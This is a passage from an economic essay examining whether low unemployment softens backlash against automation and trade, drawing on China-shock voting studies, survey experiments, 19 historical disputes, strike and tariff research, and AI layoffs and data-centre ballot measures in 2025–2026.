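| Year | Unemployment | Manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.0% | 17.3 million |
| 2003 | 6.0% | 14.5 million |
| 2007 | 4.6% | 13.9 million |
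| 2010 | 9.6% | 11.5 million |
| 2016 | 4.9% | 12.4 million |

Factories lost 5.8 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, about 3.4 million of them before the financial crisis. Imports were one cause, along with automation and weak demand.

Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American counties and congressional districts whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. They adapted the shift-share method from Autor, Dorn and Hanson's earlier study of Chinese imports and followed elections from 2000 to 2016. More exposed places became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and moved towards the Republican candidate for president. Their residents also watched more Fox News.

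Places exposed to import competition became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if they had a white majority, and more likely to elect liberal Democrats if minorities were the majority. Moderate Democrats lost in both. The political reaction to the same economic loss therefore depended on who lived in a place, and it was not always a demand for protection.

In a separate note on the 2016 election, the four economists calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese import penetration had grown half as fast. Both this claim and Frey and colleagues' similar one about robots could be right, because Trump's margins were so small that many factors could each have changed the result. The small margins also make the calculation weak evidence of how large the effect of trade was.

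Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007. They used the same method for regions, with Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the radical right's vote by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 5%. Nationalist and isolationist parties in general also gained. Voters seemed to respond to conditions in their region as well as to their own jobs. In a companion study, *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), they found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more support to leaving the European Union in the June 2016 referendum.

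### Why the largest effects came when unemployment was low

Britain voted for Brexit and the United States elected Trump in 2016, when unemployment in both countries was about 5%. This suggests that a tight national job market is not enough to prevent a backlash. Most of the imports had arrived years earlier.

One possible explanation is that people were angry sooner but had nobody to vote for. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that in 2004 Kerry accepted offshoring as inevitable and proposed only to remove tax rules that rewarded it, while Bush strongly supported global trade. American voters who wanted to stop imports had no major-party candidate until 2016. Several European countries already had radical-right parties, and voters there moved toward them while imports were still rising. Autor and colleagues also found that the American shift began before 2016, so Trump seems to have gained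 from a change already under way.

Part of the economic harm was also delayed. In *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble* (2016), Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo argue that construction jobs absorbed many people without degrees who would otherwise have felt the loss of factory jobs before 2007. When construction collapsed, both kinds of work were scarce. This fits the idea that people may accept displacement in a boom and react to it in the next slump.

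Lasting labour-market slack in the places that lost factories probably explains why the anger survived the recovery. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the growth in Chinese competition levelled off around 2010 but that exposed areas still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. About 86% of the factory jobs lost to imports showed up as a fall in the share of local people with any job. Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers. Most others stayed, and many stopped looking for work, so the local unemployment rate would understate the damage.

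This evidence supports part of the claim about timing. Displaced workers in 2016 lived in areas with slack job markets even though the national market was tight, and those who had stayed could still vote. The evidence does not prove that slack caused the shift towards Trump, because import competition also changed these areas in other ways. A better test would compare equally exposed areas that had and had not recovered by 2016. If slack sustained the backlash, the areas that recovered should have moved less towards Trump.

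Low national unemployment did not prevent trade restrictions. In 2018, when the rate averaged 3.9%, Trump put tariffs on steel, aluminium and then a wide range of Chinese goods. He could do this without new legislation because Congress had given presidents these powers decades earlier. No similar law let a president tax robots. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024), in *Help for the Heartland?*, found that the tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected. Even so, people in protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, so voters may have rewarded him for trying to protect jobs.

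### Lower turnout after robots, but not after imports

Comparing robots with imports shows whether the cause of a lost job affects the political reaction. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) calculates how exposed 722 commuting zones were to robots and to Chinese imports, then tracks the number of votes cast in each county from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. It uses robot adoption in five European countries and Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as instruments, and controls for population, migration, education, swing-state status and spending on television campaign advertisements.

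The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of exposure.

| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in manufacturing employment | About −1 point | About −5 points |
| Yearly household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in votes, presidential elections | −1.0 point | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Growth in votes, House elections | −1.3 points | +1.8 points (barely significant) |

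Imports did more damage to factory jobs than robots did, and the two caused similar losses of income, but only robots reduced voting. The difference between their effects on voting was statistically significant in both kinds of election. Votes grew by an average of 7.9% over eight years, so a loss of one percentage point is noticeable.

One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a fall in turnout of about one percentage point. Chugunova and colleagues convert this into about 13 fewer voters per robot, while other research has attributed the loss of roughly six jobs to each robot. Chugunova and colleagues' total of about a million missing voters every eight years depends on the strong assumption that robots had no effect on voting where there were few of them, because the method compares places with each other.

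They also used a national survey to check whether the individuals at risk were the ones who didn't vote. People one standard deviation more exposed to robots were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election. This is weaker evidence than the county results. Like Anelli and colleagues, the researchers predicted exposure from personal background, including the father's occupation. After they controlled for age, schooling and sex, family background accounted for much of the remaining variation in predicted exposure, and people from manual workers' families may vote less for other reasons. Their measure of import exposure used each person's current industry, so it missed displaced workers who had changed industries.

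Abstaining is closer to what Hirschman called exit and does not count as backlash. It could hide discontent from politicians who look only at how people vote. If the people who stopped voting were mostly Democrats, some of the Republican gain that Frey and colleagues found came from Democrats staying at home rather than switching parties.

### Whether people think government can help

To find out why robots and imports had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment with 835 Americans in February and March 2021. Each person read a short news article about factory layoffs caused by either labour-saving technology, foreign competition (mainly from China), or a management reorganization.

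Readers thought the layoffs equally harmful in all three versions, but their views on whether anyone could have stopped them depended on which version they read. Among those who read about technology, 49.5% called the layoffs inevitable, compared with 30.3% of those who read about trade. In the technology group, 6% thought the federal government could have prevented them, compared with 21% in the trade group. People who expect nothing from the government have less reason to vote, which would explain the fall in turnout.

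The experiment supports only part of that explanation. The researchers did not observe whether anyone voted, and all three groups agreed strongly that voting was important. Participants were 36 years old on average and leaned slightly left, so they were not typical of people in the places that lost factories. Those who read about technology were more likely to say that politicians paid the problem too little attention, which one would not expect from people who had given up on politics.

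Politicians may also have given these voters less reason to turn out. Campaigns bought fewer and cheaper advertisements in areas with many robots, and the ones they ran there more often mentioned jobs together with trade, a message that offers little to people who lost their jobs to machines. But campaigns may have avoided these areas because turnout was already low.

Dani Rodrik and Rafael Di Tella had used the same kind of article earlier in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), which asked Americans whether the government should respond to layoffs by doing nothing, helping the workers financially or limiting imports. Layoffs caused by trade produced the strongest demand for import limits, especially when the work had gone to a poorer country. Even layoffs caused by technology increased demand for import limits. Clinton supporters who read about layoffs caused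 by trade became as protectionist as Trump supporters who had read nothing about layoffs.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested whether attributing layoffs to automation changes which policies people support. In August and September 2022, she surveyed 2,977 Americans, who read that a food manufacturer would lay off 20% of its staff. One group received no explanation, and the others read that machines would take over part of production. About three-quarters of the group given no explanation favoured retraining and financial help for the workers. Attributing the layoffs to automation did not significantly change support for that help, for taxes and rules on firms, or for limits on trade and immigration.

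Two other answers suggest why. The share who thought firms were justified in replacing people with robots rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 35.7%. Readers also became more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own. Because every group read about layoffs, the experiment measures only the effect of naming the cause, not any anger that layoffs provoke whatever their cause.

Ladreit found signs that people who lose work to machines blame foreigners. In the group that received no explanation, people who said a robot had once displaced them were more likely than others to want tariffs and limits on immigration. On an index combining the two policies, the gap was 0.41 standard deviations. Among those told that automation was the cause, the gap was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant. She concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause explain part of the hostility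 to trade and immigration that follows automation. But the drop of 0.21 is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap nearly disappeared in a third group, but its members had also read that the American government ranked among the most effective in the world, which may explain the difference.

In other experiments that Ladreit reviews, information about automation also changed policy views very little. Zhang (2019) told Americans how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, which corrected their beliefs but left their views on redistribution, immigration and trade unchanged. The one exception was Wu (2022), in which reading about automation made people more willing to restrict how companies use new technology. People may demand limits on machines only when someone offers that option explicitly. Ladreit asked about regulating "the ways in which firms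 operate" and did not mention technology.

People can also fear automation while the job market is strong. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in early 2019, when American unemployment was below 4%. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment in their country, but only about a quarter feared for their own jobs. Telling respondents that earlier research had found no net job loss from robots reduced the general fear. It also made technological optimists want less government action, but did not change pessimists' policy views.

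None of these experiments varied the state of the job market, but American unemployment was about 6% during Chugunova and colleagues' survey and about 3.6% during Ladreit's. Both surveys found little demand for the government to stop automation, which hints that having someone to blame matters more than the unemployment rate. They asked different people different questions, though, and reading about a stranger's layoff is not much like losing a job in a town with no other work.

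## The historical cases side by side

Unlike the experiments on layoffs, the historical cases took place in very different job markets. The table classifies 19 of them. A case fits the claim if resistance was stronger where or when the affected workers had few other jobs. It contradicts the claim if resistance was at least as strong when work was plentiful, or if workers stayed quiet in a slump. A case is undecided if work was plentiful nationally but scarce locally, or the reverse, or the evidence is too mixed to call.

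| Case | National unemployment | Other work | Organization | Speed of displacement | Resistance and outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire cloth finishing, 1802–16 | No rate; men scarce in wartime | Better in wartime | Strong craft control | Delayed until peace | Strikes and arson; clothiers held back for years | Contradicts: workers won while men were scarce |
| Luddites, 1811–12 | No rate; trade slump | Poor | Scattered knitters, skilled croppers | Mostly gradual | Machine-breaking; failed | Undecided: slump, but many machines were old |
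| Threshing machines, 1810–30 | No rate; farm slump by 1830 | Better near factory towns | None | Gradual | Riots; threshers left many districts for a decade | Fits: smaller effect near factory towns |
| American factories, 1920–40 | 3% (1929), 25% (1933) | Slow to find even in 1928 | Unions accepted machines | Fast in the 1920s | Calls for limits in the 1930s; few and short-lived laws | Fits: demands grew with unemployment |
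| Dial telephones, US, 1919–40 | 3–25% | Office work for the young | Company-run unions | Minutes, after years of notice | Almost none; dial spread | Contradicts: quiet in the slump too |
| Automation scare, US, 1955–66 | 3.8–6.8% | Poor in mining and factory towns | Large industrial unions | Gradual | Alarm; retraining and regional aid | Undecided: slack brought aid, not limits |
| New York typesetting, 1948–74 | 3–7% | Little in the same trade | Strong craft union | Delayed two decades | Strikes and a veto; jobs for life | Contradicts: veto won in a boom |
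| Containers, US Pacific, 1960–72 | 5.5% (1960), 6.0% (1971) | Shared through hiring halls | Strong | Faster after 1966 | Bargain, then a strike; pay guarantees | Undecided: calm at 5.5%, strike at 6.0% |
| Containers, US Atlantic, 1962–69 | 5.5%, falling to 3.5% | Older men tied to their piers | Strong but divided | Fast | Repeated strikes; pay guarantees | Contradicts: strikes went on as unemployment fell |
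| Containers, Britain, 1967–72 | 2–4% | Plentiful at first | Strong | Fast | Strikes; no compulsory redundancy | Contradicts: frequent strikes at low unemployment |
| Containers, Rotterdam, 1960s–70s | Low; port short of men | Plentiful | Permanent jobs | Fast | Two unofficial stoppages | Fits: scarcity brought job security |
| Driverless port equipment, 2016–25 | 6–7% (Netherlands), 4% (US) | Unclear | Strong | Gradual | Strikes; job guarantees in Rotterdam, ban on US Atlantic | Contradicts: strikes in slack and tight markets |
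| Cash machines, US, 1970s–2007 | 4.0–9.7% | Branches multiplying | Few unions | Gradual | None over jobs | Contradicts: quiet even in 1982 |
| Cash machines, Britain, 1967–95 | 2% to over 10% | Banks growing until 1988 | Unions able to strike | Gradual | Strikes once banks cut staff | Contradicts: conflict followed cuts, not unemployment |
| Computers in Indian banks, 1970s–80s | High | Scarce outside banks | Strong, state employer | Slow | Negotiated limits; years of delay | Fits: unemployment was a stated reason |
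| Robots, Japan, 1968–85 | 1–3% | Transfers within the firm | Company unions | Gradual | Very little; written job security | Fits: calm during a labour shortage |
| Robots, US, 2011–16 | 8.9%, falling to 5% | Varied by area | Shrinking unions | Gradual | Votes; no limits on robots | Undecided: no test of local slack |
| Offshoring, US, 2002–06 | 6.0% (2003) | Poor in the jobless recovery | Weak | Small numbers | Many bills; limits on public contracts | Fits: outcry followed the slump |
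| Chinese imports, US, 2000–18 | 3.9–9.6% | Poor for years in exposed towns | Shrinking unions | Fast | Votes; tariffs | Undecided: tight nation, slack towns |

### What the table can bear

Six cases fit the claim, eight contradict it and five are undecided. If the job market had no bearing on resistance, each of the 14 decided cases would be equally likely to fit the claim or contradict it. At least 11 would then fit by chance about 3% of the time, and at least 10 about 9% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only if 11 or more fit. Six is well short of that, but 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

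The count is also easy to change. The British bank case could reasonably move to the other column, because staff at TSB struck in January 1993, when unemployment was above 10%. That would make the count seven to seven. If Chinese imports then counted as a fit, on the view that the job market that mattered was the one in the exposed towns, the count would be eight to seven in the claim's favour. Without the five port cases, the original count would be five to five. Those cases are not really separate tests, since port employers and unions knew about each other's bargains.

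Anyone who codes these cases already knows how they ended and can easily find a phrase that explains each result. The table also probably omits many machines that nobody protested against. It understates the support for the claim if most of those machines arrived in booms, and overstates it if many arrived in slumps.

In five of the eight contradictions, well-organized workers fought a machine while labour was fairly scarce, as the leverage argument predicts. In two others, American telephone operators and bank tellers faced a terrible job market but had no effective union, and they resisted very little. So organization seems to affect whether workers resist in the workplace, and a slump does not make them organized.

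Growth in the occupation also distinguishes the quiet cases better than the national rate does. The numbers of operators, tellers, Japanese car workers and, before 1988, British bank staff held steady or rose while the machines spread, as did hours of Pacific dock work before 1966. This comparison also relies partly on hindsight, because a worker in 1966 could not know how long the growth would last.

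### Employers automate in booms and in slumps

The clearest evidence that labour shortages lead employers to automate comes from a change in American farm labour policy. Until the end of 1964, agreements with Mexico let nearly half a million seasonal workers, known as braceros, work on American farms each year. The government ended the agreements to raise wages and employment for American farm workers.

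Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used archival records to work out how many braceros each state had employed. They then compared states that lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour with states that lost none. Farm wages and employment followed similar paths in both groups. Farmers replaced few of the braceros with Americans, unauthorized Mexican workers or other foreigners. Instead, they adopted labour-saving machinery or, if none existed for their crops, changed what they grew.

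The shortage affected invention as well as adoption. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used the text of patents to match them to crops and found a sharp rise in innovation for the crops that had lost the most workers, especially for labour-intensive tasks. The braceros had gone home and had no American vote, so the new machines displaced few people who could object.

Something similar happened after the pandemic, when American employers had up to two vacancies for each unemployed person. Dueholm, Kalyani and Ozkan (2024), in *Does Worker Scarcity Spur Investment, Automation and Productivity?*, analysed companies' earnings calls and concluded that higher wages and difficulty in hiring had prompted some firms to automate. The calls ran from 2002 to 2024, according to ITIF (2024), a technology think tank. Executives' explanations on these calls need some caution, because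 they may prefer to tell investors about a labour shortage than about a plan to cut staff. American robot sales reached 12,305 in the second quarter of 2022, the third quarterly record in a row and 25% more than a year earlier, according to trade-association figures in Fortune (2022).

A labour shortage can also delay new technology. Lipowski (2024) found in *No Teens, No Tech* that after a 2001 education reform reduced the supply of trainees in Germany, firms with fewer trainees invested less in technology. Young workers are cheaper to train on new equipment than experienced ones. Employers who lack people to do a task have a reason to buy a machine, but they may have to wait if they lack people to run it.

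Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared job advertisements in American metropolitan areas before and after the recession that began in late 2007. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the areas that the recession hit harder, and requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. Requirements rose most for routine office work. Employers in the harder-hit areas, and firms that raised their requirements, also invested more in equipment.

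The extra requirements outlasted the slump and came with new investment, which suggests that production had changed lastingly, and not only that employers had more applicants to choose from. In the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn add that such bursts of change are harder on workers than gradual change because many people's skills lose value at once.

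The effect of automation on protest depends on what happens to existing staff. Suppose a plant with 100 posts buys machines that do the work of ten people. In a boom, ten posts may be vacant, so nobody has to leave. If the plant buys the same machines in a slump, when every post is filled and orders are down, ten people lose their jobs just as other plants are cutting too. This supports the claim that backlash is stronger when jobs are scarce, though through the number of people displaced and not only through how they react.

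Economists disagree about how far this pattern explains jobless recoveries. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued that American recoveries since the early 1990s created few jobs because employers eliminated routine, middle-skill work during recessions, and the displaced workers took time to move into other occupations. Other rich countries were losing the same kinds of jobs, so Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, checked whether those countries had jobless recoveries too.

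Graetz and Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions, but employment did not. Jobs also recovered no more slowly in industries with more routine work or more robots. These results suggest that technology alone does not turn a recession into a long jobs slump. They are compatible with Hershbein and Kahn's results, which concern the methods employers adopted in one country, not how quickly total employment recovered. A summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, mentions two conditions particular to the United States that may have contributed to slow job recoveries there: extended unemployment benefits, and declining unions that could do less to stop employers from replacing workers.

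### Strikes rise when jobs are plentiful, with exceptions

Most research finds that strikes are more common when unemployment is low, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Petach estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment is associated with 14% fewer large stoppages. When he controlled for anything that affected all states in the same month, the estimate for new stoppages fell to about 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That version compares only differences between states, so the link may come mostly from the national business cycle. The estimate that also counts continuing stoppages stayed large but became imprecise.

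Petach also overstates the fall in strikes after a state enters a recession. He reports 41 to 74% fewer new stoppages because he treats the coefficients of an exponential model as percentages. A coefficient of −0.740 means a fall of 1 − *e*^(−0.740), or 52%. Converted this way, his estimates run from 34 to 52%, and the 34% estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. Recessions did not change absences for holidays or illness, which supports his view that the effect works through bargaining power.

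Petach also reviews older American work relevant to this reasoning. Juliet Schor and Samuel Bowles found in 1987 that workers struck less in years when losing a job would cost them more, so a high cost of job loss seems to discourage this form of resistance. Workers with leverage also have less to gain from striking than they once did. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers found that American strikes fell by about 90% between 1970 and 2000, and that strikes since 1981 have, on average, brought no improvement in pay, hours or benefits.

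McConnell (1990), in *Cyclical Fluctuations in Strike Activity*, examined contracts and strikes from 1970 to 1981. Strikes were most common in industries doing badly compared with the rest of the economy and in regions where unemployment was low. A strike costs a firm less when demand for its product is weak, so the firm has less reason to settle. It costs workers less when other jobs are nearby. An occupation losing work to machines in a prosperous region matches that combination quite closely.

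Harrison and Stewart's *Is Strike Behavior Cyclical?* (1994) found that strikes in Canada rose in good times, partly because workers struck more often while a contract was still in force. In manufacturing, the increase was confined to strikes over matters other than wages, which would include disputes over machinery, safety and working practices. Regional conditions made no difference in the Canadian data, so McConnell's regional result may not hold everywhere.

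### Tariffs no longer follow unemployment

Tariffs are a useful comparison because governments have used them for more than a century to protect workers from competition. Rose (2013), in *The March of an Economic Idea?*, found that protection used to rise in recessions, as economists had long assumed, but no longer does. The correlation between American tariffs and unemployment was +0.35 from 1890 to 1939 and −0.44 from 1950 to 2010. Tariffs fell over much of the later period for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, so the negative correlation may partly reflect two separate trends.

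Rose's international evidence is stronger. He tested whether six measures of protection were linked to how far a country's output was from its trend, controlling for fixed differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same year. Only two of his 30 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Nor did protection rise around the 327 deep recessions he examined, in which a country went from growth to a fall in output of at least 2%. Even the global slump of 2009 brought no surge in anti-dumping cases, which governments open against imports they consider unfairly cheap.

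He checked whether floating exchange rates, larger welfare states or World Trade Organization rules could explain the change, and none seemed to. By elimination, he suggested that economists had persuaded governments that protection does harm, though he had no direct evidence for this. He expected protection to keep declining. The American tariffs of 2018 went against that forecast but not against his main finding, since unemployment was low that year.

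His method cannot separate voters' demand for protection from governments' willingness to supply it. Voters may still want more protection in a slump while governments refuse. The offshoring bills of 2004, few of which passed, look like an example.

### Financial crises move votes more than ordinary recessions do

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 to compare politics after recessions with and without a banking crisis. Its figures for extremist parties start in 1919. The far-right vote averaged about 10% in the five years after a banking crisis, compared with about 6% in the five years before, while the far left did not gain.

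After ordinary recessions since the Second World War, the far right gained only about a quarter as much as after banking crises, and that gain could have been due to chance. Between the wars, ordinary recessions helped the far right more than half as much as banking crises did. Funke and colleagues conclude that banking crises are special, not just deeper than other recessions, but their post-war evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Five years after the deepest recessions without a banking crisis, the far right's gain was about four-fifths as large as after a banking crisis, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

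They think voters may see an oil shock as bad luck, but a banking crisis as the fault of politicians and of the bankers whom governments then rescue with public money. That agrees with the experiments in which having someone to blame mattered more than the size of the loss.

Street protest followed a similar pattern. Before a banking crisis, the average country had about 1.2 general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations a year, and afterwards it had nearly three. Protest barely changed after ordinary post-war recessions. These general strikes were aimed at government policy, so the pattern is consistent with the finding that strikes against employers become rarer in a slump, when workers have less leverage over them.

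Most of these effects fade. The far right's gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year, and almost every political measure had returned to its earlier level within ten years. But local damage can last much longer, as it did in the towns that lost factories to Chinese imports.

### A narrower claim

None of this general research was about machines specifically, so it is evidence about *c*, the general effect of the job market on unrest, but not about *d*, the effect of the job market on how people react to a technology. The best evidence on *d* is still the comparison of English parishes near and far from factory towns. There also seems to be no single *d*, because its sign changes with the form of resistance. The table gives the version of the claim that best fits the evidence.

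| Form of backlash | Rises with | Level that matters most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riots and machine-breaking | Slack | District | Fair: English parishes, with weak tests of the split by distance |
| Strikes against employers | Tightness | Nation or region, in an industry that is doing badly | Fair for strikes in general, thin for strikes over machines |
| Contract limits on machines | Tightness, for workers with a strong union | Occupation | Weak: a few craft and dock unions |
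| Protest against governments | Slack after a banking crisis | Nation | Good for unrest in general, none for machines |
| Votes for nationalist parties | Slack after a banking crisis, or lasting local slack | Nation and district | Good for crises and imports, untested for robots |
| Laws that help displaced workers | Slack | Nation | Fair: American laws of the 1930s and 1961–62 |
| Laws that restrict the technology or the trade | No steady link since 1950 | Nation | Good for tariffs, weak for machines |

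Low national unemployment does least to prevent a backlash when a technology hits one well-organized occupation, whose workers can strike, or towns with little other work, whose residents can cast protest votes for years after the rest of the country has recovered. When a technology instead leads employers to leave a few posts unfilled in each of many occupations, people have much less to organize around, whatever the unemployment rate.

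## The reaction to AI in a low-unemployment economy, 2022 to 2026

American employers have so far dismissed few people because of generative AI and have instead left posts unfilled in many occupations, the pattern that gives people least to organize around. Unemployment has been below 5% since September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yet in the autumn of 2026 American voters rejected data centres, which train and run AI models, in almost every local ballot measure on them. Either a backlash has begun in a good job market, which would count against the claim about timing, or the fight over data centres is about something other than jobs.

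### Few layoffs and little hiring

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from a first published figure of 4.6% a year earlier, according to CFO Dive. The fall makes the job market look better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the rate fell because people left the labour force. The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. If all of those people were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.6%. Their leaving must have lowered the rate by less than that implies, since some of them will have retired.

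Workers are still fairly scarce relative to job openings. The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026) and 7.7 million job openings in October (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026). That is about 0.9 unemployed people per opening, compared with 0.5 in early 2022 and 6.5 in 2009.

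A job opening helps a displaced worker only when an employer fills it. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026) reports an October hiring rate of 3.4% of employment and a layoff rate of 1%, near its historic low. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. People with jobs are unusually safe from layoffs, but people without one can wait a long time to be hired. Wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so even people who kept their jobs could buy slightly less.

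Rainey quotes one economist who describes the job market as full employment and another who calls the November report "shockingly weak". For displaced workers the hiring rate matters most, because it determines how easily they can find another job. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Goldman Sachs found that people displaced by AI now take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and over do worst.

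### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give. The totals in the table come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures come from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) and, for October, from Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. The AI figure for 2025 is calculated from the reported rise of 160%.

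| Period | Announced job cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | About 54,800 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but they announced 41% fewer cuts in total. More than half of that fall came from government, which had shed an unusually large number of jobs in 2025.

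The AI cuts are also small next to ordinary turnover. The hiring figures imply about 159 million jobs, so a layoff rate of 1% means roughly 1.6 million layoffs a month. In 2026 employers blamed AI for an average of 13,000 announced cuts a month, equal to less than 1% of monthly layoffs. Even November's total would be 1.3%, and not all of those cuts will happen soon. Procter & Gamble, which announced one of the month's biggest planned cuts, expects to take until 2030 to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30%.

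The count could be too high, because chief executives who want to cut costs may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Newsweek that AI often seemed to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives wanted anyway. The count could also be too low, because it misses jobs that disappear when employers stop replacing people who leave. Layoff figures missed the same kind of loss among telephone operators and bank tellers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman sees pressure in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and higher unemployment among early-career technology workers than in the technology industry as a whole.

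Other figures suggest the opposite. In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that look vulnerable to AI. Their combined gain exceeded the net rise of 214,000 across all industries. Recent graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than workers in general since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

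*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, alongside 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres. The gains exceed the losses, but few laid-off graphic designers will take construction jobs.

A larger wave of layoffs may come in a slump. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns, and that the bank thinks AI could displace one worker in 11. Hershbein and Kahn's evidence from the last financial crisis supports the finding about downturns. If Briggs is right, low unemployment in 2026 shows little about how people will react once AI displaces them in large numbers, because most of the displacement has not happened.

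### Unions and polls

The clearest union fight over generative AI took place in Hollywood in 2023, when unemployment was below 4%. Screenwriters struck for 148 days and actors for 118. The writers won a rule barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Pay was at least as important to both unions. The strikes fit the leverage argument. They also fit McConnell's finding that strikes are most common where other jobs are plentiful but the industry is doing badly, since studios were cutting back on streaming shows. Like the typographers and the dockworkers, the writers and actors already had strong unions.

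Americans dislike AI but seldom treat it as a political priority. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall in the newsletter Free Systems, reviewed the polls and found that AI was not among voters' 20 most important issues, although at the start of the year it had been rising faster than any other. In an April Fox News poll that let people name any issue, at most 1% named AI. These opinions help to show what policies people might support if someone proposed them, but they are not themselves a backlash.

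Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level. The researchers varied these features independently to measure how much each one mattered. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap on either of the other features.

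The survey also suggests that a country's unemployment rate does not determine how much its people want AI regulated. Support for regulation was among the highest in the United States, where unemployment was 4.4%, and in Britain, where it was a little over 5%. The two countries with the lowest support were India and South Africa, where unemployment was about 32%. The comparison is rough because AI probably threatens fewer jobs in South Africa, and Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in poorer countries may care more about growth.

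Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation either. This is odd if fear of job loss is the main motive, since AI threatens some occupations much more than others. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in every occupation share the worry. Most people may instead want regulation for reasons unrelated to their jobs. People who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation, which is consistent with both explanations.

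### The votes on data centres

J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, 40 of which went against development. The firm's strategist Stephanie Aliaga, quoted by Cameron, concluded that voters had rejected the expansion of AI. Cameron adds that the issue also hurt some candidates who had supported data centres. Aliaga noted that attempts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or made little progress.

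The result of 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to national opinion, because a local measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have organized. It does show that opponents could win majorities and not just draw crowds to meetings. It is harder to establish what those majorities were voting against, and there are at least five possibilities.

Electricity prices are an obvious source of anger about AI. Cameron describes data centres as a stand-in for wider worries about the cost of living, with their use of power and water as the main complaints. This fits a year in which prices rose faster than wages. It also complicates the claim that low unemployment softens the backlash. Inflation tends to be higher when the economy is growing strongly, so the conditions that calm displaced workers may also increase anger over electricity bills.

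Some opponents of data centres would probably have opposed any industrial building of that size, such as a warehouse. Hall cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that the movement owes more to local resistance to construction than to AI.

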